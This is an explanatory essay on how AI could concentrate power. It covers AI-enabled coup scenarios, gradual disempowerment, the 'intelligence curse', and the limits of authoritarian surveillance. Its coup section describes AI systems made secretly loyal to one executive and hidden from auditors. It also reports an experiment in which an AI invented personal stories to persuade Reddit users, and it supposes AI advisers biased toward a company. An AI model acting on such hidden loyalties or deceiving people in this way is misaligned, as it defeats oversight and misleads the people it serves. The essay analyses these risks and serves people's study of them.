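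One of Forethought's scenarios combines all three risk factors. In 2030 the US government merges frontier AI development into a single project under a Dr Nathan Reeves. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons, and his AI adviser suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. No one outside the project has AI good enough to detect this. When the president escalates a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House.

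This scenario depends almost entirely on there being only one AI project. If there were two, each could use its AI to inspect the other's. Davidson suggests that one company's system could operate a military robot while a competitor's had the power to shut it down. Forethought therefore recommends against centralising AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

### Elected leaders who dismantle checks

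An elected leader could also seize power without robot soldiers. The leader could use AI to look for weaknesses in constitutional safeguards, plan political strategy, produce propaganda, monitor opponents, and replace civil servants who might refuse or leak orders. This could happen gradually, without any single event that looks like a coup.

This route is the most plausible because leaders have already done most of it without AI. Davidson cites Hungary as well as Venezuela, and notes that many commentators see something similar in the United States. These power struggles go back and forth for years, and in Venezuela the future ruler spent time in prison before he won an election. Davidson thinks better AI could tip such a struggle in a leader's favor if he denies it to his opponents. If the courts, opposition parties and newspapers can use systems as good as the leader's, it is much less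 clear that AI helps him more than them.

Davidson expects autocracies to be at greater risk than democracies. He thinks the executive in China and Russia has already completed at least half the steps. Using AI there might not count as a coup in the ordinary sense, since it would mostly entrench the people who already rule.

### How wealth and misinformation could help

An 80,000 Hours profile, which Hadshar also wrote, places these coups among three forces that could concentrate power: power grabs, economic forces and interference with what people can know. Each could strengthen the others. Someone who seizes a government can enrich himself and control the news, wealth buys the influence needed for a power grab, and people who can't tell what is going on are less likely to stop either.

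On the economic side, governments have a selfish reason to keep citizens healthy and educated, because such people work and pay taxes. If AI companies came to provide most of the revenue, that reason would disappear. In a more extreme scenario, one country or company grows faster than everyone else until it owns nearly everything. The profile lists demanding conditions for this. The country or company would have to start with more than half of the world's output, give up some gains from trade and stop its technology from spreading.

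Interference with knowledge could be deliberate or accidental. A company might train its AI advisers to favour its interests, or might never check whether they do. Lobbyists could use AI to persuade each member of Congress individually, with arguments, money and help with re-election. The profile describes this as the least studied of the three forces, though it says people's defences against persuasion may already be quite good.

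In the profile's own scenario, an invented company called Apex AI gains power without a coup. It gets three of the nine seats on a US council that directs AI development, and supplies the council's software. When the president tries to block an Apex merger, the council's economic models predict collapse, and his proposal fails. Members of the public ask their AI advisers about the merger and are told it is in the national interest. By 2035 the company's executives have no need to seize control of the council, although they could.

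The scenario shows how the three forces could combine, but it isn't evidence that they will. Experts who spoke to 80,000 Hours disagreed about which force matters most. The combined account has an advantage over the coup scenarios because it doesn't require any single step as dramatic as robots surrounding the White House. That also makes it harder to test, because lobbying, mergers and biased advice are common even in societies where power remains widely distributed.

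### Amodei's ranking

Some people who build these systems share the worry. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, lists four tools that could help someone seize or keep power: fully autonomous weapons, AI surveillance, AI propaganda and strategic advice from what he calls a "virtual Bismarck". He argues that current autocracies are limited by the need for humans to carry out their orders, and that AI would remove this limit.

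His ranking of who might seize power differs from Forethought's emphasis. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, then democracies that are competitive in AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies. He calls it "somewhat awkward" to include his own industry. He writes that companies have the models and expertise but lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. This is a good reason to rank them below China, but it is weaker if a company's AI ends up running the state's infrastructure, which is the case that concerns Forethought.

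Amodei also has a stake in the ranking. He supports arming democracies with AI, within limits, and restricting China's access to chips, and both policies would benefit leading American companies. But in his later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he writes that AI may soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies. He wants to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and give these weapons an "off switch" that judges or a legal review panel might control.

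### Which premises hold by December 2026

Programming and hacking are the areas where AI has come closest to what the argument requires. Amodei reports that AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies. This is a large step towards AI research without human researchers, but people still direct the work. He also says the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, proves that AI has become a tool of national strategic importance.

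The release of that model was also a small example of restricted access. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, concluded that the model was much better at exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced Anthropic's general release in June of a model of the same class, with safeguards. Only a select group therefore had the capability for about two months. This shows that safety can be a good reason to create the kind of inequality that Forethought fears, although the case is far less extreme than one person having a private superintelligence.

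The evidence on AI persuasion is mixed. Davidson told the AXRP podcast about an experiment in which University of Zurich researchers had AI argue with people on a Reddit forum. The AI tailored its arguments to each person and invented emotional stories about its own life. Davidson recalled that it was more persuasive than nearly all human commenters. But the researchers were not expected to publish the study because it broke the forum's rules. People on that forum have also invited others to change their minds, so generals deciding whether to back a coup would be harder to persuade.

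Davidson expects AI to become skilled at strategy later than at maths or programming. AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer, as it can in those two fields, whereas a political plan may take years to succeed or fail. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that the drones in Ukraine were not yet fully autonomous, and in his later essay he said a fully automated drone army sounds like science fiction today.

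By these standards, a coup with robot soldiers and a coup by a company with secretly loyal AI are both still speculative. An elected leader who uses AI to weaken checks on his power is partly a near-term threat, since the surveillance and propaganda tools already exist, but he would still need many human officials. Amodei thinks "powerful AI" is likely if current trends continue for only another year or two. If he is right, some of these classifications will soon be out of date.

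### How likely people think it is

Few people have published a probability for such a takeover, and Davidson's is the best known. He told AXRP that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was about 10 per cent, but that this figure was "very made up". The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a repost of another interview with him, gives the same figure for the next 30 years, but this isn't independent confirmation because both estimates are his.

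Davidson's reasoning is more informative than his figure, because small changes to any of his guesses could easily halve or double the result. He considers it fairly likely that a few companies will build superintelligent AI and that their leaders will want somewhat more influence. He is less sure that an executive would do something as egregious as planting a secret loyalty before the world puts checks in place, or that the technical plan would work. He suggested 40 per cent for each of the two uncertain steps, which gives 16 per cent for both. Including the fairly likely steps would lower the total. He added that his estimate should perhaps be higher, because a head of state could also attempt a coup.

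According to 80,000 Hours, users of the forecasting site Metaculus give a 30 per cent chance that a G20 country will field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030. Some routes to seizing power require such weapons, but a country could have them for decades without a coup. The 80,000 Hours profile gives no overall probability of extreme power concentration, and describes the risk only as high enough to be very concerning and far from guaranteed.

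The largest relevant survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), which covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. More than half thought that "substantial" or "extreme" concern was warranted about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. Results like this are not forecasts, although people often cite them that way, because a person can be extremely concerned about something that has a 2 per cent chance of happening. The question also didn't ask about coups, so a researcher who had read about surveillance in Xinjiang could reasonably choose "extreme" without believing that anyone will ever use AI to seize a government.

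Davidson ranks AI-enabled coups as the second most important risk from AI, below a takeover by AI itself and above terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, largely because he thinks a successful plotter could hold on to power for a very long time. However, his 10 per cent estimate is for the chance of a coup in one country, and permanent rule would require further steps.

### Safeguards, and whether a leader could remove them

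Forethought recommends that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, search their models for secret loyalties and adopt security measures that even senior executives can't bypass. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent developers and make sure no one person commands enough of it to stage a coup.

Forethought accepts that there is a real risk of a powerful leader removing these safeguards, but thinks that many leaders are opportunists who would take power if it were easy and otherwise wouldn't try. Removing some safeguards would also require other people's cooperation. For example, a government can't rewrite its contract with an AI company on its own.

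In the AXRP interview, Filan suggested that a country might become too stable if every military and government system obeyed the law. The United States, for example, exists because some British colonies broke away illegally. Davidson agreed that even a careful version of law-following AI might lock in too much. He added that the designers of an automated army can't avoid deciding what it will do in a constitutional crisis, though they may do so without realising.

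### Whether the warnings could backfire

80,000 Hours discusses three drawbacks of publishing a list of ways to overthrow a government. The list could give ambitious people ideas. It could provoke those who expect to gain from concentrated power into opposing safeguards. And if everyone believes that everyone else is planning to seize power, some may try to do it first. Safeguards against one kind of coup can also make another kind more likely. For example, more government oversight of AI companies makes a coup by a company harder but might make one by officials easier.

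The profile replies that people can work on the problem carefully by using calmer language, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs", and by focusing on transparency and audits, which are less useful to a plotter than detailed scenarios. It advises most readers to keep the risk in mind for now rather than work on it directly. The advice on language is sensible, but one of the profile's headings uses "power grabs", and Forethought's report is subtitled "How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power".

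The strength of the objection depends on the route to power. A president could see without outside help that an army of obedient robots would be useful, and Davidson calls that strategy "quite obvious". Silence about it would mainly keep legislators and officers from noticing the problem while they can still write the rules for such weapons. But a detailed account of how to hide an AI system's secret loyalty from auditors could help an executive who would never have worked it out himself. The fear of a scramble for power is also hard to dismiss, since someone who already distrusts a rival may take a warning about coups as a reason to move first.

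## The view that people could lose power gradually, with no one planning it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. A coup, by contrast, needs a plotter even if machines carry it out. The title refers to the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces the people who keep them running.

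Kulveit and colleagues start from two reasons why institutions serve people. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and institutions need people in order to function. A government, for example, depends on taxpayers, soldiers, clerks and a public that mostly obeys the law voluntarily, so it can't neglect them without harming itself. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this need protects people even more than elections do. They think it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

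People could lose power without anyone intending it. A company that replaces its staff with AI may only be trying to keep up with a competitor, and a ministry that does the same may only want shorter queues. It is also unclear who would end up with power. It could be the few people who direct the AI, but Kulveit and colleagues think much of the power might pass to AI systems, with no human really in charge.

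### The economy

For over a century, about 60 per cent of American GDP has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending is around 70 per cent of GDP. The economy is therefore mostly people making things for other people. Spending their wages gives people a say in what companies produce.

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into more complex work. AI might do the complex work too. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough, but collapse if machines end up doing everything people can. In a simplified version by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising pay would be poor evidence that workers are safe.

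Companies have several reasons to replace human workers with AI. They can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers must pay people a minimum wage, make social security contributions and follow safety rules, and few similar requirements apply to AI. People who think a job will disappear also stop training for it, which leaves employers with fewer alternatives to AI.

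In the milder outcome, people live well on dividends or state payments but direct less and less of the economy. In the severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities. This version is much more speculative because it assumes an economy can thrive without human customers.

### Culture

Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them. This has limited the damage that ideas and customs can do, since an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. That limit would weaken if AI systems could write, recommend and respond to most of the content that circulates.

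The one small example so far is Sydney, a moody, sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data for later models, and some models from other companies would reproduce the character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

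*Memetic Capture* (2026) holds that disempowerment begins in culture, because people use their values to govern everything else. It claims that social media algorithms have already shifted election outcomes. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues are more cautious in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 draft from the University of Toronto and elsewhere. They think recent fears about filter bubbles are overstated, because algorithms have had little effect compared with other factors. But they expect chatbots to have more influence, because a chatbot can answer a person's particular doubts and remember them next time.

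### The state

Kulveit and colleagues concentrate on citizens as taxpayers, as members of the security forces, and as the people who make and apply the law. A government risks losing the support of its soldiers and police if it mistreats the communities they come from. Judges and officials use discretion when a rule would produce an absurd result. AI could reduce the need for all of these people, and governments would have respectable reasons to use it, including lower costs, less corruption and fear of falling behind a rival country.

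Elections could continue even as politicians asked AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means. Over time, politicians and voters might no longer understand the answers well enough to disagree with them.

### How one change speeds up the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to correct another shifts the burden between them. If AI takes people's jobs, for example, the government can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. The payments replace lost wages, but people then depend on a government that used to depend on them. If the government regulates AI-made culture, it gains more power over what people read and watch. Giving voters more direct power would protect against both problems, but it would also make the state more vulnerable to AI's influence on culture.

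Companies can also use profits from automation to lobby for weaker rules and advertise its benefits, which leads to more automation and more profit. The tobacco industry influenced policy and public attitudes for decades without AI. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that when an elite took over one source of power in the past, people could usually push back through another. For example, workers without political rights could still strike. AI might weaken people's economic, political, military and ideological leverage at the same time.

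### AI revenue and oil revenue

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make a narrower argument, mostly about money. Countries with a lot of oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. One explanation is that rulers who can sell oil have little need for tax revenue, and so little reason to educate the people who would provide it. Drago and Laine's "intelligence curse" is the same loss of incentive in governments and companies that get their income from AI.

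A hypothetical state raises 100 billion dollars a year, half of it from income tax. Income tax then falls to 10 per cent of revenue as AI firms pay more and more tax. The state also has a school programme that costs 2 billion a year and raises income tax receipts by 5 per cent. The table shows two ways income tax's share of revenue could fall, with amounts in billions of dollars.

| | Before | AI replaces wages | AI adds new wealth |
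|---|---|---|---|
| Income tax | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Tax from AI firms | 0 | 40 | 400 |
| Other taxes | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Extra tax from the school programme | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Revenue lost if a tenth of income tax disappears | 5% | 1% | 1% |

If AI replaces wages, the programme goes from making half a billion to losing one and a half billion. If AI adds new wealth and wages hold up, the programme still pays for itself, even though income tax falls to 10 per cent of state revenue in both cases. The state's reason to invest in people therefore depends on what happens to their wages. People lose leverage either way, because a strike or a wave of emigration that removes a tenth of income tax now costs the state only 1 per cent of its revenue. The AI firms, meanwhile, could threaten to move elsewhere and take 40 or 80 per cent of state revenue with them.

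The example assumes that the government cares only about revenue and that voters can't punish it for closing schools. It also assumes that AI firms don't need an educated public and that other taxes stay the same, although people without wages would buy less and pay less sales tax.

### What happened in resource-rich states

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe weaker accountability in oil states as a consistent finding, citing the political scientist Michael Ross. The cases in *The Intelligence Curse* are more mixed. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. The two countries had similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year, and both were desperately poor when long-serving autocrats took over. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant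 mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed in abject poverty while the president's circle kept the money.

Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would protect people from a state with advanced AI, which could spot most threats early and might have drones that no uprising could defeat. Welfare can also improve without people gaining power, as in Oman, where people became much healthier but still could not remove the sultan. The oil comparison is therefore better evidence that people could lose influence than that they would end up poor.

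Norway is a clearer exception to the pattern. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person, and it is still a strong democracy. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden points out that Norway already had a stable democracy, working courts, an active press and little corruption when it found oil. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine also cite, found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already relatively democratic did not.

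This is encouraging for existing democracies, but it isn't a full test, because oil provides only about 30 per cent of the Norwegian state's revenue and the government still depends on people who work. In Saudi Arabia the figure is 75 per cent. Even the richest oil state has needed human soldiers, police and officials. But the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third of its revenue from mining, close to Norway's share from oil. Nearly three-quarters of its people live on less than $2.15 a day. Institutions, and in Congo's case a long history of war, clearly matter much more than the revenue share.

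*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing AI before governments lose their reason to look after citizens. It also claims that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record on child mortality. A tax on AI could pay for schools and pensions, but it would also make the state depend on AI for revenue, which is how the resource curse is supposed to start.

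### Why well-behaved AI would not be enough

Much AI safety research tries to make systems do what their developers or users want. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that some harms to institutions would continue however well this works. Their simplest example is a government office that has to read whatever the public sends it. After the 2020 US election, activists flooded local offices with requests for records, and Maricopa County had to move staff from running elections to finding documents. An honest AI system could help a million people write articulate complaints, and a government office would still have too few staff to read them. If the office responded with fees or complicated forms, people with less time and money would find it harder to get their complaints heard.

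They put the loss of citizens' leverage in the same category, because an AI system that does a job exactly as instructed still replaces the worker. Alignment itself could cause other harms. A government that buys a model also gets its developer's decisions about which requests to refuse and which opinions to treat as reasonable.

These mechanisms don't require AI to replace most workers, so this part of the argument is nearer-term than the rest. It is also less drastic, because an overwhelmed office is a nuisance that a legislature can fix. The same draft describes a government that adapted quickly. When fake advertisements impersonating public figures spread on social media in Taiwan, the government asked 447 randomly selected citizens to discuss what to do. The resulting law passed with support from several parties, and such advertisements fell by 94 per cent within a year.

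### Whether voters could stop it

Pensioners don't fit the theory well, because most do little paid work, yet governments are afraid to upset them. Their votes count whether or not they are economically useful, and there are many of them. Vlandas, in *Grey power, pension reforms and the politics of slow growth in Europe*, notes that nearly 22 per cent of the EU's population is 65 or over and that older citizens are more likely to vote.

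One reply is that pensioners live in a society that still needs most other adults. Workers' taxes help pay for pensions, and any government that wanted to ignore pensioners' votes would need the help of officials and soldiers who have elderly parents. Nobody knows whether votes would protect a whole population in the pensioners' position. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that liberal democracy is a historical "aberration" that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete. *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of theories about why democracies emerged and lasted, finds that large-scale automation of labour and rising inequality threaten them most. But *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, though sympathetic to this history, says there is no single accepted theory of what caused democracy. Even if economic need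 created voting rights, those rights might survive after the need is gone, as Norway's did when oil money arrived.

Hadshar, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, thinks gradual changes could be just as dangerous as deliberate seizures of power. Qureshi, interviewing her for 80,000 Hours, objected that nobody would give up such hard-won rights, and Hadshar agreed that Americans would probably keep the vote. But in the future she fears, parties use biased AI from large technology companies to choose their candidates, who compete to offer the best handouts. People go along with it because they are getting richer, while a small group decides foreign policy and investment.

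This answers the objection about formal rights better than the one about pensioners, who vote and also get much of what they want. Hadshar's scenario also requires voters to stop noticing or caring about the decisions that matter. She thinks AI could make events harder to understand, because they would move too fast or because powerful people would obscure them. She also told Qureshi that she worries more about worlds in which powerful people are actively trying to concentrate power, and that these are probably the worlds we will get. In practice, then, some people may plan for others to lose power gradually.

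Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues trace the feedback that worsens people's loss of power but omit feedback that would slow it, such as people organising when they lose their jobs. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 to demand rules on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the weavers were. Jedlička also expects the effects to differ between countries, with the European Union's labour protections reducing some of the disruption.

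The criticism is mostly right, and it makes a smooth loss of power less likely. But it doesn't show that resistance would succeed, and the machine-breakers failed. Kulveit and colleagues can also reply that a country that protects its workers may fall behind one that doesn't, so the strongest economies end up being the ones where people have the least power.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad at all. It suggests that because humans are selfish and often incompetent, AI that reliably served their interests might govern better and leave them with more effective control. It also asks why people couldn't deal with these problems as they emerge. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues respond to a similar point by arguing that institutions may have years to adapt where they once had decades, and that the changes they must adapt to could also weaken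 their ability to respond. Taiwan's experience suggests that institutions can still respond, at least to problems that people can see.

### What could be measured now

Hadshar told 80,000 Hours in December 2025 that she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI never advanced beyond its level at the time. AI has advanced since, so it would help to know whether people are losing influence.

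Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, and the pair would see a shift towards an oil state's revenue mix as a sign that the curse was taking hold. Total corporate tax is a crude measure because it also rises when banks have a good year. Tax from AI companies and heavy users of AI would be more informative, together with the amount of revenue that still comes from wages. Drago and Laine also expect large companies to stop hiring junior staff well before they dismiss senior ones, so entry-level recruitment may change sooner than labour's share of GDP.

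Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI and how much money AI spends without supervision. For culture, they would measure how much popular content people still create themselves, and for politics, how complex laws become and how much AI contributes to them. Some of these figures would be hard to interpret. A law may be complex because of human lobbyists, and a novelist who uses AI to check her grammar still controls her book.

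The most direct data so far are about individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes a large-scale analysis of real conversations with AI assistants. Some users treated the AI as an authority and apparently followed its scripts for personal decisions word for word. Among conversations that users gave feedback on, those with the potential to disempower people became more common over time, but the researchers couldn't establish why. People may be handing over more of their judgement, or the kinds of conversation that attract feedback may have changed.

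## The view that AI control is less effective than it looks

People who hold the previous three views disagree about who will end up with power, but they mostly agree that AI will help institutions control people. Sceptics think it helps much less than its buyers, sellers and critics believe. Their best argument is about prediction. To stop a protest before it starts, police have to find the organisers among millions of people who look much like them, and sceptics argue that no AI system can do this without making a great many mistakes.

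*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes "the autocrat's calibration dilemma", which concerns where to set the threshold above which a predictive system flags a person or message. Lowering the threshold helps the police catch more of their real opponents, but they also trouble more harmless people, some of whom may become opponents as a result. Raising it has the opposite effect. A better model can reduce both kinds of error, but for any given model, changing the threshold reduces one kind only by increasing the other.

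Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can make repression cheaper and faster, at least in the short run. It can recognise a face already on file, filter posts that use predictable words and sort leads for human analysts. But they doubt it can search a whole population for people the police have no reason to suspect.

Since March 2022, Chinese regulators have required large platforms to register the details of algorithms that could influence public opinion, and to update the entries when the algorithms change. Anastasopoulos and Lian interpret these filings as a sign that the government is struggling with how much error it can tolerate. This is indirect evidence at best, because the rule covers systems that recommend content to users, not those that flag suspects for the police.

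### How China left zero-Covid

Their main example is the health code that people in China carried during the pandemic. It was green, yellow or red, and its colour could determine whether someone could travel, enter a public place or leave home. Some people went into quarantine because of a red code that nobody clearly explained to them, and they had no workable way to appeal. In 2022, when depositors at rural banks in Henan wanted to travel to protest about their money, local officials reportedly turned their codes red.

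That October, banners denouncing the surveillance state and the "dictator" appeared on Sitong Bridge in Beijing. In November, people in several cities joined the White Paper protests against the lockdowns, holding up blank sheets that contained no forbidden words. On 7 December, the government announced its broadest easing of restrictions since the pandemic began. The authorities also detained or pressured some of the protesters and suppressed public discussion of the protests. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this kind of swing from tight control to sudden loosening "threshold whiplash".

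The episode shows that a state with cameras, censors and health codes could not prevent protests in several cities at once. It is weaker evidence for the calibration dilemma. The codes were meant to find infections, not dissidents, and a lockdown confines everyone in a district whatever their score, so people would probably have been angry even if the codes had made no mistakes. The economic cost of the policy was also rising, and the government stayed in power despite the protests.

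After the protests of 2022, Iran's authorities installed cameras to identify women who broke the dress code, but many women continued to defy it. The cameras also did not prevent the uprising of January 2026, when millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that a ruler with surveillance still needs people to carry out the coercion.

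### Looking for 100,000 organisers

In a hypothetical country of 1 billion adults, 100,000 organise protests. A system that catches 99 per cent of the organisers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else would flag 99,000 organisers and about 10 million other people. Only about 1 per cent of the people it flagged would be organisers, because other people outnumber organisers by about 10,000 to one.

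The police could raise the threshold until the system wrongly flags only 0.01 per cent of harmless people but catches only 60 per cent of organisers. Then 37.5 per cent of the flags would be correct, but the system would miss 40,000 organisers. The table compares these two thresholds with three other ways of using the lower one.

| | Organisers caught | Organisers missed | Harmless people flagged | Flags that are correct |
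|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 99,000 | 1,000 | 10 million | 1% |
| High threshold | 60,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 | 37.5% |
| Low threshold, then a second check with independent errors | 98,010 | 1,990 | 100,000 | 49.5% |
| Low threshold, then a second check that repeats some errors | 98,010 | 1,990 | 1.1 million | 8% |
| Low threshold, used only on 1 million people with police records | 49,500 | 50,500 | 9,500 | 84% |

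Anastasopoulos and Lian write that "no amount of processing power" can change the arithmetic of rare events. That claim is too strong, because the result depends on error rates, which a better model might lower. If a system caught 99 per cent of organisers and wrongly flagged only one harmless person in a million, 99 per cent of its flags would be correct. Nobody has shown a system that predicts dissent anywhere near that well.

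Skeptics' better reason for doubting that anyone will build a reliable detection model is that people adapt. Once the police treat a keyword or a travel pattern as suspicious, people with something to hide avoid it, and a model trained on their past behaviour becomes less accurate. Protesters in Hong Kong used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers against cameras, and some protesters leave their phones at home. The police can adapt too, so detection remains possible, but a model's accuracy on last year's data is a poor guide to its accuracy next year.

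### Checking the alerts a second time

One reply is that the police can recheck the people the first system flags instead of arresting them all. Combining several mediocre tests this way can achieve accuracy that no single threshold could. If the second check has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, it clears 99 per cent of the harmless people who were flagged and keeps 99 per cent of the organisers. About half of the remaining flags are then correct. A third independent check would raise this to 99 per cent while still catching about 97,000 organisers.

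Two checks are independent if a harmless person who fails the first is no more likely than any other harmless person to fail the second. In practice, he is often more likely to fail it. A location model may flag a night-shift worker who travels at odd hours and carries a phone registered to his brother, and an officer who opens the same file may find him just as suspicious. If a local official has falsified the file, every check that relies on it will repeat the error. An officer who has seen the computer's score may also simply agree with it, and police in Xinjiang had orders to follow the scores they were given.

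Suppose that, for reasons like these, a tenth of the harmless people who fail the first check will always fail the second too. More than a million harmless people would then remain under suspicion, and only about 8 per cent of the flags would be correct. Adding more checks with the same weakness would hardly help.

A second check run only on people the first one flagged can't find organisers the first one missed. The police could instead run both checks on everyone and investigate anyone flagged by either, but that would produce more false alarms, and an organiser who leaves her phone at home may escape both.

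Human checks are also slow. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that alerts pile up while analysts work through them, which removes the speed that made AI attractive. The delay depends on the number of officials and the time each case takes. A force of 200,000, like Xinjiang's, could spend ten minutes on each of 10 million alerts and finish in about a day. But few people could judge a stranger's politics in ten minutes and be wrong only 1 per cent of the time. If each case took a week, the work would take about a year, and many of the alerts would be useless by then.

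The AI of 2026 changes this argument most by removing much of the bottleneck in reviewing files. A language model can read 10 million files that would otherwise need 200,000 officials. But if it reads only the file that produced the first alert, it doesn't provide an independent check. Interviews, informers and house searches provide new information, and they still mostly need people.

The police can also avoid searching the whole population. In Truex's interview *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Molly Roberts, who studies Chinese censorship, says China collects data especially on people with a history of dissent and tries to stop them before they act. Suppose 1 million people have such records, including half of the country's organisers. The original system, used only on them, would be right 84 per cent of the time, but it would miss every organiser without a record. AI may therefore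 be quite good at keeping known opponents quiet but poor at anticipating a protest by people who have never protested before.

### Whether rulers mind the mistakes

The dilemma constrains only a ruler who cares about avoiding both kinds of error. Jennifer Pan, a Stanford scholar of Chinese politics who took part in the same interview, has argued that Chinese officials will tolerate many false positives to avoid any false negatives. They would choose the low threshold and accept the mass internment that results.

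Pan thinks the backlash in 2022 came because the lockdowns had made daily life worse for a large share of the population. She isn't sure there will be a backlash if false alarms affect only a few people and everyone else notices less street crime. In the example above, the low threshold flags 1 per cent of adults. If most of them belonged to one minority, as the people detained in Xinjiang did, the majority might hardly notice. Roberts adds that surveillance may provoke less anger as it becomes more accurate, which would strengthen it.

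This is a good reply to the claim that false positives must eventually bring a regime down, but it doesn't resolve the other half of the dilemma, because a government that doesn't mind hurting innocent people still has to pay officers to investigate them. China could probably afford this better than most countries. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, Law (2026), a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent 1,332 billion yuan, or about $199 billion, on "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military budget. Law says it is unclear whether AI has significantly reduced such costs.

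A system that doesn't work very well can also control people if they believe it works. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether the guard is watching. They think the bluff fails once people see the system make mistakes, and they advise democrats to publicise its failures. Equipment makers make claims that democrats could challenge. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) reports that firms at a Beijing exhibition promoted cameras that supposedly measure a suspect's vital signs and even "core motivation".

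But it matters what kind of failure people see. When officials in Henan turned depositors' codes red, the codes worked as the officials intended. People learned that the system was unfair, which could make them angrier, but they also learned that it could stop them from travelling, which is a reason to fear it.

### What frightened people do not write

Another sceptical argument is that repression spoils the information that AI learns from. A censor's model needs examples of forbidden opinions, but people who fear punishment don't write them down. Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, and other researchers describe this as a basic difficulty for repressive AI, because the more a state silences people, the less its models can learn about what they would say if they were free.

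The political scientist Eddie Yang tested the accuracy of AI censorship in China. Yang took 10 million posts from the Chinese platform Weibo and scored them with a model that a Chinese social media company used to detect political sensitivity, as Farrell (2023) explains in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang found that accuracy fell as repression increased, and fell most in political crises, when people suddenly write things they had kept to themselves. Training on more censored posts barely helped. Adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, which was not censored, improved accuracy significantly.

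Free countries may therefore be helping China's censors without meaning to. Law thinks the help is limited, because Chinese users have their own slang and wordplay that foreign posts don't contain. He advises Chinese people on Western platforms to write plainly, so that the censors can't learn this slang and wordplay from their posts.

A related argument, made by Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) in *Spirals of Delusion*, is that AI can mislead autocratic rulers, despite the common belief that it favours them because they can collect so much data. Officials whose careers depend on a number will manipulate it, and a model that learns from it will reproduce the false figures. Democracies have biased models too, but their journalists and opposition politicians can point out the bias, which few people in an autocracy dare to do. Rulers who don't know how angry people are may be surprised by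 a small incident that grows into a revolution, as in Tunisia before the Arab Spring. Farrell later admitted that the essay's bold arguments were better described as "plausibility claims", and presented Yang's work as the real test.

Yang tested a model that sorts posts by sensitivity. Today's large language models are trained on enormous amounts of uncensored text, which probably includes much of the foreign material that improved his results. These models can also often work out a new joke from its context. The argument about censorship is therefore weaker than it was in 2023, although Chinese platforms still employ human censors.

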